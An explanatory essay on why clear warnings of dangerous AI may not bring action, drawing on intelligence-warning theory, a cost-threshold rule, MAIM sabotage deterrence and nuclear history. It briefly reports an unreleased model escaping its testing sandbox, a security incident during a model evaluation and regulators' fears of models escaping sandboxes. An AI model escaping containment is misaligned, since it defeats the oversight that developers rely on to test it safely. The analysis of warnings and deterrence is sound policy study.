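# Why a clear warning of a dangerous AI development might not lead to action

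## What a warning is, what acting first means, and what it costs

Companies that build advanced AI test their models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out major cyberattacks. Governments worry about other states having the same capabilities. Both hope that someone will learn of a danger early enough to act. A warning is evidence that serious harm is likely unless someone intervenes, and it counts as a warning only once it reaches a person or body with the power to intervene.

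People sometimes receive such a warning, understand it and still do not act. This is a warning-response gap, and people disagree about how large it will be for AI. Some think a clear enough warning will bring action, because nobody with the power to stop a catastrophe would let it happen. Others think that whoever acts first loses reputation, allies and legitimacy, so everyone waits for someone else. Still others think waiting is often the right decision, because warnings can be wrong and acting on a wrong one can do great damage.

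Two episodes from 2026 illustrate the range of situations. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which the company was testing it. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly reported them to the US government. In August a company had to decide what to do about its own model, whereas in December companies warned a state about a danger that lay partly in what laboratories elsewhere might find for themselves.

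### Failing to warn and failing to act

Most of the vocabulary comes from intelligence services, which have had this problem for much longer than AI companies. Proctor (2025), reviewing *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how the book's editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, sort failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect a threat or to communicate it. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning but do not act on it.

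*Born to warn*, an essay by Grønning and Stenslie for the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence (KCSI) in London, gives examples that fit each type. The failure before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is Type A, or close to it. Israeli services had collected reports of fighters training against replicas of Israeli installations, but the head of military intelligence admitted within days of the attack that "we failed to warn". Type B fits the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when American leaders mistrusted their intelligence services and ignored what those services had collected on the spread of the virus in China and beyond.

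Only Type B failures belong to the warning-response gap, and the two types need different remedies. Better tests of AI models, or better intelligence on foreign laboratories, would reduce Type A failures but might do nothing for Type B.

The two types are not always easy to tell apart, and Proctor notes that several of the book's 16 cases are debatable. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as having warned somebody. Henry Kissinger reportedly told an intelligence official, "You warned me, but you did not convince me", which puts the blame on the person giving the warning. Grønning and Stenslie think there are limits to how far an intelligence service must go to persuade its readers. Still, the recipient must at least know that a warning has arrived. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a study of the warning literature and practitioners' opinions, treats making this clear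 as the most important attribute of an effective warning. A safety team that put an alarming test result on page 90 of a technical report would struggle to show that it had warned its chief executive.

Inaction is also not always a mistake. In the same study, Proctor found two ideas of what a warning is for. In the older literature, which grew out of the fear of surprise attack, a warning has to prompt an action. An organisation either disrupts the attack or suffers it, so success is easy to recognise. Practitioners working today overwhelmingly told him that a warning has to prompt a decision, which may be a decision to do nothing. Grønning and Stenslie agree with the practitioners, provided that the decision is conscious and informed. On this view, a warning-response gap shows only that nobody acted. Judging whether somebody should have acted also requires an account of what acting would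 have cost and achieved.

Intelligence writers call a warning strategic when it is broad and long-range, and tactical when it is specific about time and scope. Tactical warnings are generally easier to act on. Proctor would retire both terms because people use them inconsistently, but the contrast is useful for AI, where much of the warning is strategic. People warn that models will probably be able to do something dangerous within a few years, but don't specify who would use them to do it, when, or against what target.

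People in AI governance often put their hopes in a more vivid kind of warning, a warning shot, which is an event that shows a larger danger to come without itself being a catastrophe. Usage varies widely. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, applies the phrase both to a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and to the much milder Hugging Face incident of 2026, a security incident that arose while OpenAI was evaluating a model and involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, another 2026 post, lists conditions for an event to bring an effective response, including that it comes early enough, that people see AI as the cause, and that somebody has a workable policy ready.

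Whether an event meets that description depends partly on the observer. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern pointed out that one person may see a warning shot where another sees an easily patched bug. An incident therefore becomes a warning only if someone with the power to act draws that conclusion from it.

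### Who receives the warning, and what they can do

A warning may go to a company, a state, or a coalition of companies or states. It may be about the recipient's own dangerous model, or about a rival project that the recipient sees as a threat. A rival project is another company's or state's effort to build more powerful AI. The recipient's options are quite different in each case.

| Recipient | If the danger is its own model | If the danger is a rival project |
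|---|---|---|
| Company | Report the problem, restrict access, delay or cancel a release, pause training | Pass evidence to a government, argue for rules that bind everyone |
| State | Order tests, block a release, halt training within its own borders | Protest, negotiate, impose export controls or sanctions, sabotage, attack |
| Coalition | Agree on common limits or a common pause | Demand inspections, impose joint sanctions, sabotage or attack together |

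Reporting is the mildest of these steps, and in California it is already a legal duty under SB 53, a law on developers of frontier AI models. According to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly, the state's Office of Emergency Services administers the reporting system, and developers must also explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The statutory text on the legal site CounselStack gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Because every frontier developer must file the same report, a company that files one does not stand out much from its competitors.

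Delaying a release or pausing training is different, because competitors need not do the same. Pacing is a gentler form of restraint, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on the day Heath reported the company's pause, cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence of growing risk. It also cites preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Thresholds like this can be the basis of a trigger commitment, a promise to take a stated step if a stated sign appears.

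Acting first means taking a step with serious downsides in response to a warning, before others do. Companies mostly do this by restraining themselves, while a state that faces a rival mostly does it by coercion. A company that pauses mainly harms its own position, and it can start again next month. A state that sabotages a foreign data centre harms somebody else, who may retaliate, and it cannot undo the sabotage if it later changes its mind. Evidence that companies restrain themselves is therefore weak evidence about whether states will attack, and vice versa.

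Some responses to a warning fall outside both categories. After their discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the move of their own systems to newer cryptographic standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. This takes money and engineers' time, but a company that secures its own systems gives up no product and threatens nobody. Where such defensive measures are enough, the problem of who goes first hardly arises.

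### Preemption and prevention

When a warning concerns a rival state, writers on AI use the language of war, but they do not always distinguish preemption from prevention. Preemption is striking first in the belief that an attack is imminent, while prevention is acting now against a threat that one expects to grow.

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive. A state that preempts would rather avoid war, but it expects one in any case and wants the advantage of striking first. A state that acts preventively wants war soon because it expects its rival to grow stronger. Levy calls this "better now than later" logic. The worry about relative power is most acute when the rival is about to cross some threshold, of which acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility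 in 2007 were both preventive.

An attack on a foreign AI project would in most cases be prevention too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect capable states to threaten to "preemptively sabotage" AI projects that look like imminent threats to their survival. But on their account, those states would be trying to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an insurmountable geopolitical advantage. By Levy's test, that is an adverse shift in power rather than an incoming attack, so the sabotage would be preventive. The distinction between prevention and preemption would nearly disappear only if a state believed that its rival would finish the system and use it to attack almost at once.

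Levy uses "preventive war" only for military force. Sanctions, covert action, alliances and arms-building can serve the same aim, but he excludes them because a broader definition groups too many different things together and makes it harder to say what caused what. Debates about AI need a word that covers all of these measures, and "prevention" is adequate. Levy's objection is still a good reason to specify each time whether the measure is a sanction, an act of sabotage or an attack.

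Whether an act is called preemption or prevention matters mainly because other people judge the two differently. The foreword to a monograph by the strategist Colin Gray, which the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute published in 2007, describes preemption as uncontroversial and prevention as controversial, and criticises officials and analysts for confusing them. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report that a University of Maryland researcher wrote for the Pentagon, argues that academics who criticise others for blurring the terms also have trouble separating them, and that much of the distinction is a strong moral preference. Even if that is right, the distinction still matters, because a state that acts preventively has to deal with the moral preferences of its allies and its own citizens.

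In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, the philosopher Ezekiel Vergara proposes distinguishing preemptive war from preventive war by how certain the coming violation of rights is, rather than by how soon it will happen. If Vergara is right, a sufficiently clear warning about a rival AI project could justify treating an attack on it as preemption even if the danger were years away. The usual account would not allow this, because it requires the threat to be near in time.

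### The costs of acting first, and a rule

Beyond the direct expense of the step, whoever acts first may lose reputation, allied support and legitimacy. Their reputation suffers if they are seen as an aggressor, an alarmist or a weak competitor. They lose allied support when partners did not agree to the action, and legitimacy when others judge it unlawful or unjustified. A state that attacks is likely to suffer all three losses, whereas for a company that pauses, the loss of reputation will usually be the largest.

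A simple rule shows how these costs bear on the decision. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, and L the loss if it is true and nobody acts. Let e be the share of that loss which acting would avert, and C the cost to whoever acts first. A recipient who does nothing faces an expected loss of p × L. One who acts pays C whether or not the warning is true, and if it is true still suffers the part of the loss that action could not avert, so the expected total is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is the cheaper course when the second figure is below the first, which reduces to:

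**p × e × L > C**

Stated as a threshold, the rule is that the recipient should act when p is greater than C ÷ (e × L). Proctor describes a familiar way of ranking threats by expected cost, which is likelihood multiplied by impact. That is p × L, which leaves out e and C. A threat can therefore rank first and still not justify action, if nothing the recipient can do would help much or if C is too high.

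Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but suppose for illustration that the loss L is 100, the cost C is 20, and the action would avert half the loss, so e is 0.5. The threshold is then 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, and a recipient who thinks the warning 40% likely to be true is on the borderline. If the action would avert only 15% of the loss, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.33. No probability can exceed 1, so even certainty would not be enough. With these values of L and C, the same is true whenever e is 0.2 or less.

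Low values of e are easy to imagine. Levy observes that a limited strike may bring too little benefit to be worth the risk if the adversary can rebuild within a few years. A company faces the same problem if it cancels a dangerous model and a competitor releases a similar one a few months later.

Sharing the cost can lower the threshold. If four actors move together and split the 20 evenly, each bears 5, and with e back at 0.5 the threshold for each falls to 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. A warning too doubtful for one of them to act on alone can now justify acting together. This assumes that each of the four counts the whole loss of 100 as its own, as it might with a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. If each would bear only a quarter of the loss, the threshold is 0.4 again, so sharing the cost doesn't lower it.

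The terms also change over time. Proctor describes a dilemma for intelligence services: an early warning leaves more room to respond but rests on thinner evidence, and by the time the evidence is satisfactory, an effective response may be impossible. In the rule's terms, p tends to rise as e falls. With L at 100 and C at 20, p might be 0.3 and e 0.5 early on, which gives 15, too little to justify acting. Later, p might be 0.9 and e 0.15, which gives 13.5, also too little. In between, with p at 0.6 and e at 0.35, the product is 21 and acting is just worthwhile. A recipient who waits for near-certainty would miss that moment, though the rule leaves out the value that waiting for better evidence can have.

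A warning is clearer mostly when its source has a low rate of false alarms. Suppose a company believes, before testing, that there is a 10% chance its new model is dangerous. It runs a test that flags 90% of dangerous models but also 30% of harmless ones, and the test flags the model. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%, still short of the 40% threshold. If the test flagged only 5% of harmless models, the same result would put the chance at about 67%, and the company should act. After repeated false alarms, recipients learn to discount warnings. Grønning and Stenslie add in the KCSI essay that a successful warning can have the same effect, because the threat never materialises and people conclude that it was never real.

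A clearer warning directly changes only p. Stronger evidence that a model is dangerous does not make a pause more effective or stop competitors from taking the company's customers. The one possible indirect effect is that certainty could make an attack on a rival project easier to justify, and so lower its legitimacy cost, if others accepted Vergara's argument. But they would also have to see the evidence and believe it, and a government whose warning comes from secret intelligence may be unable to show it to them. When the obstacle is a low e or a high C, a recipient can be entirely convinced of the danger and still see no reason to act first.

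## The view that a clear warning will bring action

People who expect a clear warning to bring action can answer that an AI catastrophe would be so large that the cost of going first hardly matters. Suppose the loss L is 10,000 rather than 100, with C still at 20. Then an action that averts only 1% of the loss is worth taking if the warning is at least 20% likely to be true. The loss would also fall on the people who make the decision.

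The *Warning shots* post in The Real AI applies this argument to political leaders. Its author rejects the common belief that governments will do nothing about AI until a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or 9/11. With most hazards, politicians could wait because their own lives were not clearly at risk, and some acted only when a public outcry forced them to. AI could kill everyone, including politicians, and there may be no smaller accident beforehand. The author expects leaders who realise this to treat the danger "like a possible war with a rival power: extremely seriously".

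A lot depends on whether they do realise it. The author blames inaction on inattention and false narratives, thinks both are fixable, and reports that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. The reaction to that year's security incidents gives this some support. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, describes a flurry of proposals, including a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" and a plan from Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. Proposing a halt is much easier than imposing one, though. A commenter on the post also doubted that leaders would become alarmed through reasoning, arguing that people mostly change such beliefs after something visceral happens to them.

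People who already believe the warning are a harder case for this view. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, lists estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, including 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 20% from Elon Musk. Both men run companies that build advanced AI, and those companies carry on even though the men know their own lives are at stake. Perhaps they think that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. If so, a politician who came to share their fear might reach the same conclusion.

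The comparison with war also has a drawback, because governments that fear a war usually arm. Gunitsky describes the work of the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that treating a threat to all humanity as a matter of national security can make the threat worse. In September 2026, China's state security minister wrote that American AI endangered Chinese infrastructure, while its internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping their sandboxes. The minister's fear is a reason to compete with the United States or act against it, whereas the regulator's is a reason to control everyone's models, including China's.

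### Sabotage of a rival project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that "states will not sit by quietly" if a rival comes close to superintelligence. They use the term for AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that kept control of such a system could dominate every other state, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so either outcome would threaten other states' survival. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument, extends it to Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting the technology first and so has strong reason to threaten sabotage.

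They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, so none makes one. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do and partly a recommendation that they organise this deterrence by agreeing on inspections and on responses that start mild and escalate. Three RAND Corporation analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), responded critically in the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to them and to other critics in a September 2025 essay.

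A state must detect a project before it can act against it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do this because the data centres are very large and give off a lot of heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and intelligence services need little reason to spy on them. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond.

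Finding a data centre is much easier than finding out what the models inside it can do. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates the RAND objections and doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. A rival can also advance in steps so small that none clearly crosses a line. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, since a state cannot make a convincing threat about something it cannot yet observe.

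Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems keen to find out where the limit is. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but it gives less support to the claim that a warning will bring action. Vagueness may make the rival cautious, but the official who has to order the sabotage still has only ambiguous evidence.

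The state must also be able to disable what it has found. As reasons to think it could, Hendrycks and Khoja cite hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings too large to put underground easily, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Mazarr answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Subtler attacks may only cause delay, because a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to the last good copy. MIRI's analysis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. The analysis adds that its author had never seen a tabletop exercise in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development.

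According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a regime also needs laboratories that are secure enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival states can't watch and sabotage them. If laboratories became very resistant to covert attack, rival states would have only missiles left to stop them, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable.

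Even a rival capable of sabotage may fail to deter a state from continuing its project. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the RAND commentary's argument that a state that halts its project bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose project a rival destroys, because both lose the project. Let q be the chance that a rival destroys the project, G the gain if the project succeeds, and D any damage beyond the loss of the project itself. Stopping is worth 0, and continuing is worth (1 − q) × G − q × D. If D is 0, continuing is never worse than stopping, however likely the sabotage. If G is 100, D has to exceed about 11 to deter the state when q is 0.9, and 100 when q is 0.5.

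Sabotage therefore has to be nearly certain to work, or the saboteur has to threaten something much worse than the loss of a project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some state might keep racing anyway, though they doubt that any would if it expected a robust response. They say sabotage would still be useful, because a state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. But slowing a rival achieves less than stopping it, and the value of the delay depends on what everyone does with the extra time.

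The remaining danger is escalation. A state that starts with small covert attacks gives its rival a chance to back down, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. They also say that early attacks can signal that the rival has crossed a line. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because the victim of an anonymous attack learns that somebody objects but not whom to negotiate with or what would make the attacks stop. The RAND analysts feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that misperception would lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may be right, but the danger would still give a government a reason to hesitate.

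An incident from the spring of 2026 shows how misperception could work. According to Biddle, who relies on a CNN report, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report indicating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, but the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The warning very nearly led to action that could have started a war between nuclear powers.

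In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the chain, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if America alone has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25%. The 60% for China's attacks is the most relevant to whether a warning brings action, because it applies to a government that already believes the danger. Delaney thinks that the strategic logic for attacking is strong but that the decision may be psychologically and institutionally hard to make. These figures are one person's judgements, and Gunitsky's caution that estimates of doom express confidence rather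 than measure odds applies to them too.

Mazarr doubts the prediction for a different reason. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so leaders would not face the prospect of defeat at any single moment. He also sees little sign that leaders in either Washington or Beijing currently think in MAIM's terms. If he is right, the clear warning that is supposed to set off sabotage may never come.

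### The warning about fission

*Warning shots* suggests that nuclear weapons are perhaps the best precedent, since governments grasped their power before anyone had detonated one. It is right about the timing. In August 1939, less than a year after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to draft. It warned that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" might be possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. Roosevelt learned of the letter in October and set up a committee that month, almost six years before the first nuclear test.

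The committee's first grant was only $6,000. The effort grew as the evidence became more specific. In 1940 two physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. In 1941 a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. In October of that year Roosevelt approved a much larger programme, which became the Manhattan Project. This supports the view that clearer warnings bring stronger action.

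But all of that action went into building the bomb. In his letter, Einstein recommended speeding up experiments and securing a supply of uranium ore. Frisch and Peierls thought the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. The Allies did sabotage the German program, most famously at a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943, but they were already at war with Germany and kept working on their own bomb throughout. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but the project continued. Scientists who had built the first bombs founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

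Szilard had first tried restraint, asking other physicists early in 1939 to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but a group in Paris published anyway. American physicists largely stopped publishing on fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the silence, correctly took it as a sign of a secret programme, and in 1942 wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet bomb.

People can read warnings about AI in the same way. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) describes a hypothetical terrorist who uses AI to create a devastating bioweapon, after which AI companies insist they must rush ahead to build a better defence against pandemics. *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review) describes a common belief among American policymakers that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI wins. Someone who believes this has a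 reason to hurry when they hear that a rival is close.

Those who expect restraint can point out that a superintelligence might destroy the state that builds it, whereas a bomb poses no such threat to its owner. But that difference alone is not enough to produce restraint. Suppose a government thinks that its rival will build superintelligence whatever happens, and that whoever builds it will keep control with probability s. If control holds, the government gains G if it built first and loses D if its rival did. If control fails, the government loses L, whoever built it.

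- Building first is worth s × G − (1 − s) × L.
- Standing aside is worth −s × D − (1 − s) × L.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the choice. Building first is better by s × (G + D), however large L is. If s is 0.8, G and D are 100 and L is 1,000, building first is worth −120 and standing aside −280. A government that fully understood the danger would therefore still race if it expected its rival to, even though each side would do better, with a payoff of 0, if neither built anything. This calculation assumes that racing does not change s. If haste makes loss of control more likely, slowing down has some value even for a government acting alone.

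Each side, then, usually needs some assurance about the other before a warning will lead to restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ability to sabotage provides this assurance, because wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating. *Against racing to AGI* likewise holds that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. MIRI's analysis would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, but the earlier limit would delay some of AI's benefits.

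The United States and the Soviet Union did not find such an assurance after 1945. *Warning shots* notes that both at least ostensibly wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details. One of those details was who would disarm first. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would give up its bombs only once a system of international control was working, while Soviet negotiators wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The talks failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

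## The view that the costs of moving first will prevent it

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. American leaders considered preventive war during the first decade of the Cold War but never began one. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a monograph for the US Air Force, reports that moral revulsion at the idea played a leading role in the Truman and Eisenhower administrations' decisions. Officials also believed that the American people would reject preventive war outright. The Office of Net Assessment report also considers moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason.

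People who think the costs of moving first will prevent action point to cases like this, where leaders took a threat seriously and still held back.

### How rarely states preempt

The main research finding behind this view comes from the political scientist Dan Reiter. *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found that only three wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He wanted to see how many wars had begun in the way Cold War strategists feared, with two states each coming to believe that the other was about to attack and rushing to strike first.

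Part of Reiter's explanation is political. Striking first may bring a military advantage, but the attacker also looks like the aggressor and can lose the support of other states. Israel's decision not to strike first in October 1973 is a standard example. RAND also cites Reiter's point that leaders know a crisis can push both sides towards attacking, and therefore use diplomacy to avoid wars they do not want.

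The rarity of preemption does not show which explanation is right, though, because other explanations also predict it. The political scientist Richard Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, thinks preemption is rare because an enemy's preparations are ambiguous. Troops preparing to attack look much like troops who fear being attacked. On this account, leaders hold back because p, the probability that the warning is true, is too low, whether or not striking first has political costs.

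Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War* gives another explanation for why preemptive wars are rare. War is costly for both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Preemptive war occurs when the advantage of striking first outweighs these costs, which rarely happens. Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and war would cost each of them 15. Fighting is worth 50 − 15, or 35, to each, so both prefer any split that gives them at least 35. If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning to 60%, each side demands at least 45, and any split that gives each between 45 and 55 still satisfies both. If it raises the chance to 70%, each demands at least 55, and no peaceful split is possible because the demands add up to more than 100.

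Reiter found that preemptive wars are rare. If that is mainly because war is so costly, their rarity is weak evidence of how often states will sabotage each other's AI projects, since covert sabotage of a data centre would cost the attacker much less than a war. If the cost in the example were 5 instead of 15, a 60% chance of winning would be enough to rule out a settlement. RAND similarly expected the costs of the Iraq war to discourage another large invasion but to matter far less for small operations, especially covert ones. It also notes that its cases cannot include any covert attack that stayed secret.

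Scholars disagree about how many wars were preemptive. According to RAND, some would drop the First World War from Reiter's count, because the great powers went to war in 1914 more to keep their commitments to allies than to strike first. Stephen Van Evera thinks there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter allows, and stresses that the few that happened were devastating. A count of wars also leaves out every crisis in which a state expected an attack but didn't strike first, so nobody can use it to work out what share of frightened states held back.

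### Prevention is more common

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) found many more first strikes than Reiter did. It used databases covering the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, and estimated that between 19% and 33% were preemptive or preventive. Its best estimate, 29%, is about 23 wars, whereas Reiter's three would be about 4% of the same list.

The two results are compatible, because Lindley counted both kinds of war together. His databases do not record how imminent a threat was, so he could not separate preemption from prevention. He also had to infer motives, so he counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. The test is crude, since a contented state may attack for other reasons, but it suggests that many more wars are preventive than preemptive.

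Reiter's evidence on preemption gives the view less support in the case of AI, because an attack on a rival's project would usually be prevention. RAND lists eight wars among major powers since 1792 that one of them started to avoid a decline in its relative power, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. Betts also calls preventive wars common, at least if one believes attackers' stated reasons. If political costs were decisive, one would expect them to discourage prevention even more than preemption, because other states judge prevention more harshly. However, states have many more opportunities for prevention, since rivals rise and decline all the time, while a state seldom has reason to think it is about to be attacked.

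The trend over time also gives some reason to doubt this view. Lindley found that preemptive and preventive wars made up 15–18% of major wars between 1815 and 1900 but 30–39% after 1945, when the UN Charter prohibited most uses of force. One possible reason is that wars of conquest became rarer, which would raise the share of other wars even if states had not become more willing to strike first.

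Political costs may still restrain some governments more than others. Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, studied how declining dominant powers respond to a rising challenger. Authoritarian leaders in this position preferred preventive war, but no democracy had ever started one. Democracies accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on the challenger's type of government. According to RAND, Schweller's explanation is that democracies have norms against starting wars and their governments find it hard to rally voters for war.

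RAND considered this finding increasingly doubtful by 2006. Jack Levy and Joseph Gochal had studied Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as a preventive war by a democracy, and in 2003 the United States led a preventive invasion of Iraq. Schweller's narrower claim could survive both cases, because neither attacker was a dominant power facing a challenger for its position. It is also the claim closest to a contest between the United States and China over advanced AI. But restraint may not be unique to democracies. RAND cites Richard Ned Lebow's evidence that imperial Germany had better opportunities to fight Russia well before 1914, but that domestic pressure and concern for its international reputation made them hard to take.

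If states rarely strike first even when they expect an attack, surprise attacks should often succeed against countries that had some warning. Betts argued in *Surprise Despite Warning* (1980) that they do. The victims usually saw contrary signs alongside the evidence of an attack, and earlier alarms had often not been followed by one. Leaders also hesitated to mobilise, because it was expensive and might provoke the enemy. The expense and the risk of provocation are costs of acting that apply even to defensive steps.

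In his 2003 essay, Betts adds that there are many cases where preemption would have been justified but nobody attempted it. His example is Pearl Harbor, where American forces could reasonably have attacked the Japanese carriers on their way to Hawaii. However, they never found the carriers, so nobody had to decide whether to attack them. This was a Type A intelligence failure, and it doesn't show whether the political consequences would have stopped an attack.

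### Reputation

When a government strikes first, people see the damage but not the attack it may have prevented. The government has to persuade them that the peace they had before the strike was about to end, and a successful strike can destroy the best evidence that the threat was real. RAND warns that states that attack first, even for defensive reasons, risk being seen as reckless. At best this makes alliances harder to form, and at worst other states ally against the attacker or attack it preventively.

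If the threat turns out not to have existed, the next warning will also be less credible. Suppose a government's allies think it equally likely that its warnings are right 90% of the time or only 30% of the time. They will give its first warning a 60% chance of being right. If that warning proves false, their estimate of the chance that the government's warnings are right 90% of the time falls from 50% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. They will then give the next warning only a 37.5% chance of being right.

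The United States lost credibility after it invaded Iraq and found neither a large arsenal of chemical and biological weapons nor a substantial nuclear programme. RAND concluded that both American intelligence on such weapons and any policymaker who argued for another attack would be far less credible afterwards.

Concern for reputation can also give leaders a reason to act rather than wait. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Kennedy administration expected heavy losses in the coming elections if it appeared too soft on the Soviet Union. RAND also observes that the Bush administration cared less than its recent predecessors about diplomatic fallout, which made a first strike more likely. How strongly concern for reputation deters a leader from acting therefore depends partly on whose opinion that leader cares about.

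A company that delays a model after an alarming test result is in a similar position. Its customers notice the delay but not any accident it prevented. If a competitor releases a comparable model and nothing goes wrong, the company looks as if it panicked, and people may dismiss its next warning as timidity or marketing. Unlike a government that relies on secret intelligence, the company can let outsiders examine its tests, but publishing the details of a dangerous capability might help someone use it.

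A company can also avoid the embarrassment by keeping quiet. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises this possibility for a pandemic that somebody created with the help of a commercial model. The company might have the incriminating conversations in its records but prefer to conceal them. Concern for its reputation would then weaken the warning itself as well as the response to it.

### Allies and partners

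A state that goes to war often needs other states to supply weapons, lend money, open their bases and airspace, or vote with it at the United Nations. The leaders of those states have to justify this help to their citizens, which is much easier if the state they are helping was attacked. If it struck first, these leaders can say that it chose the war without consulting them. Many states therefore prefer to be the victim, as RAND puts it, and give up chances to strike first.

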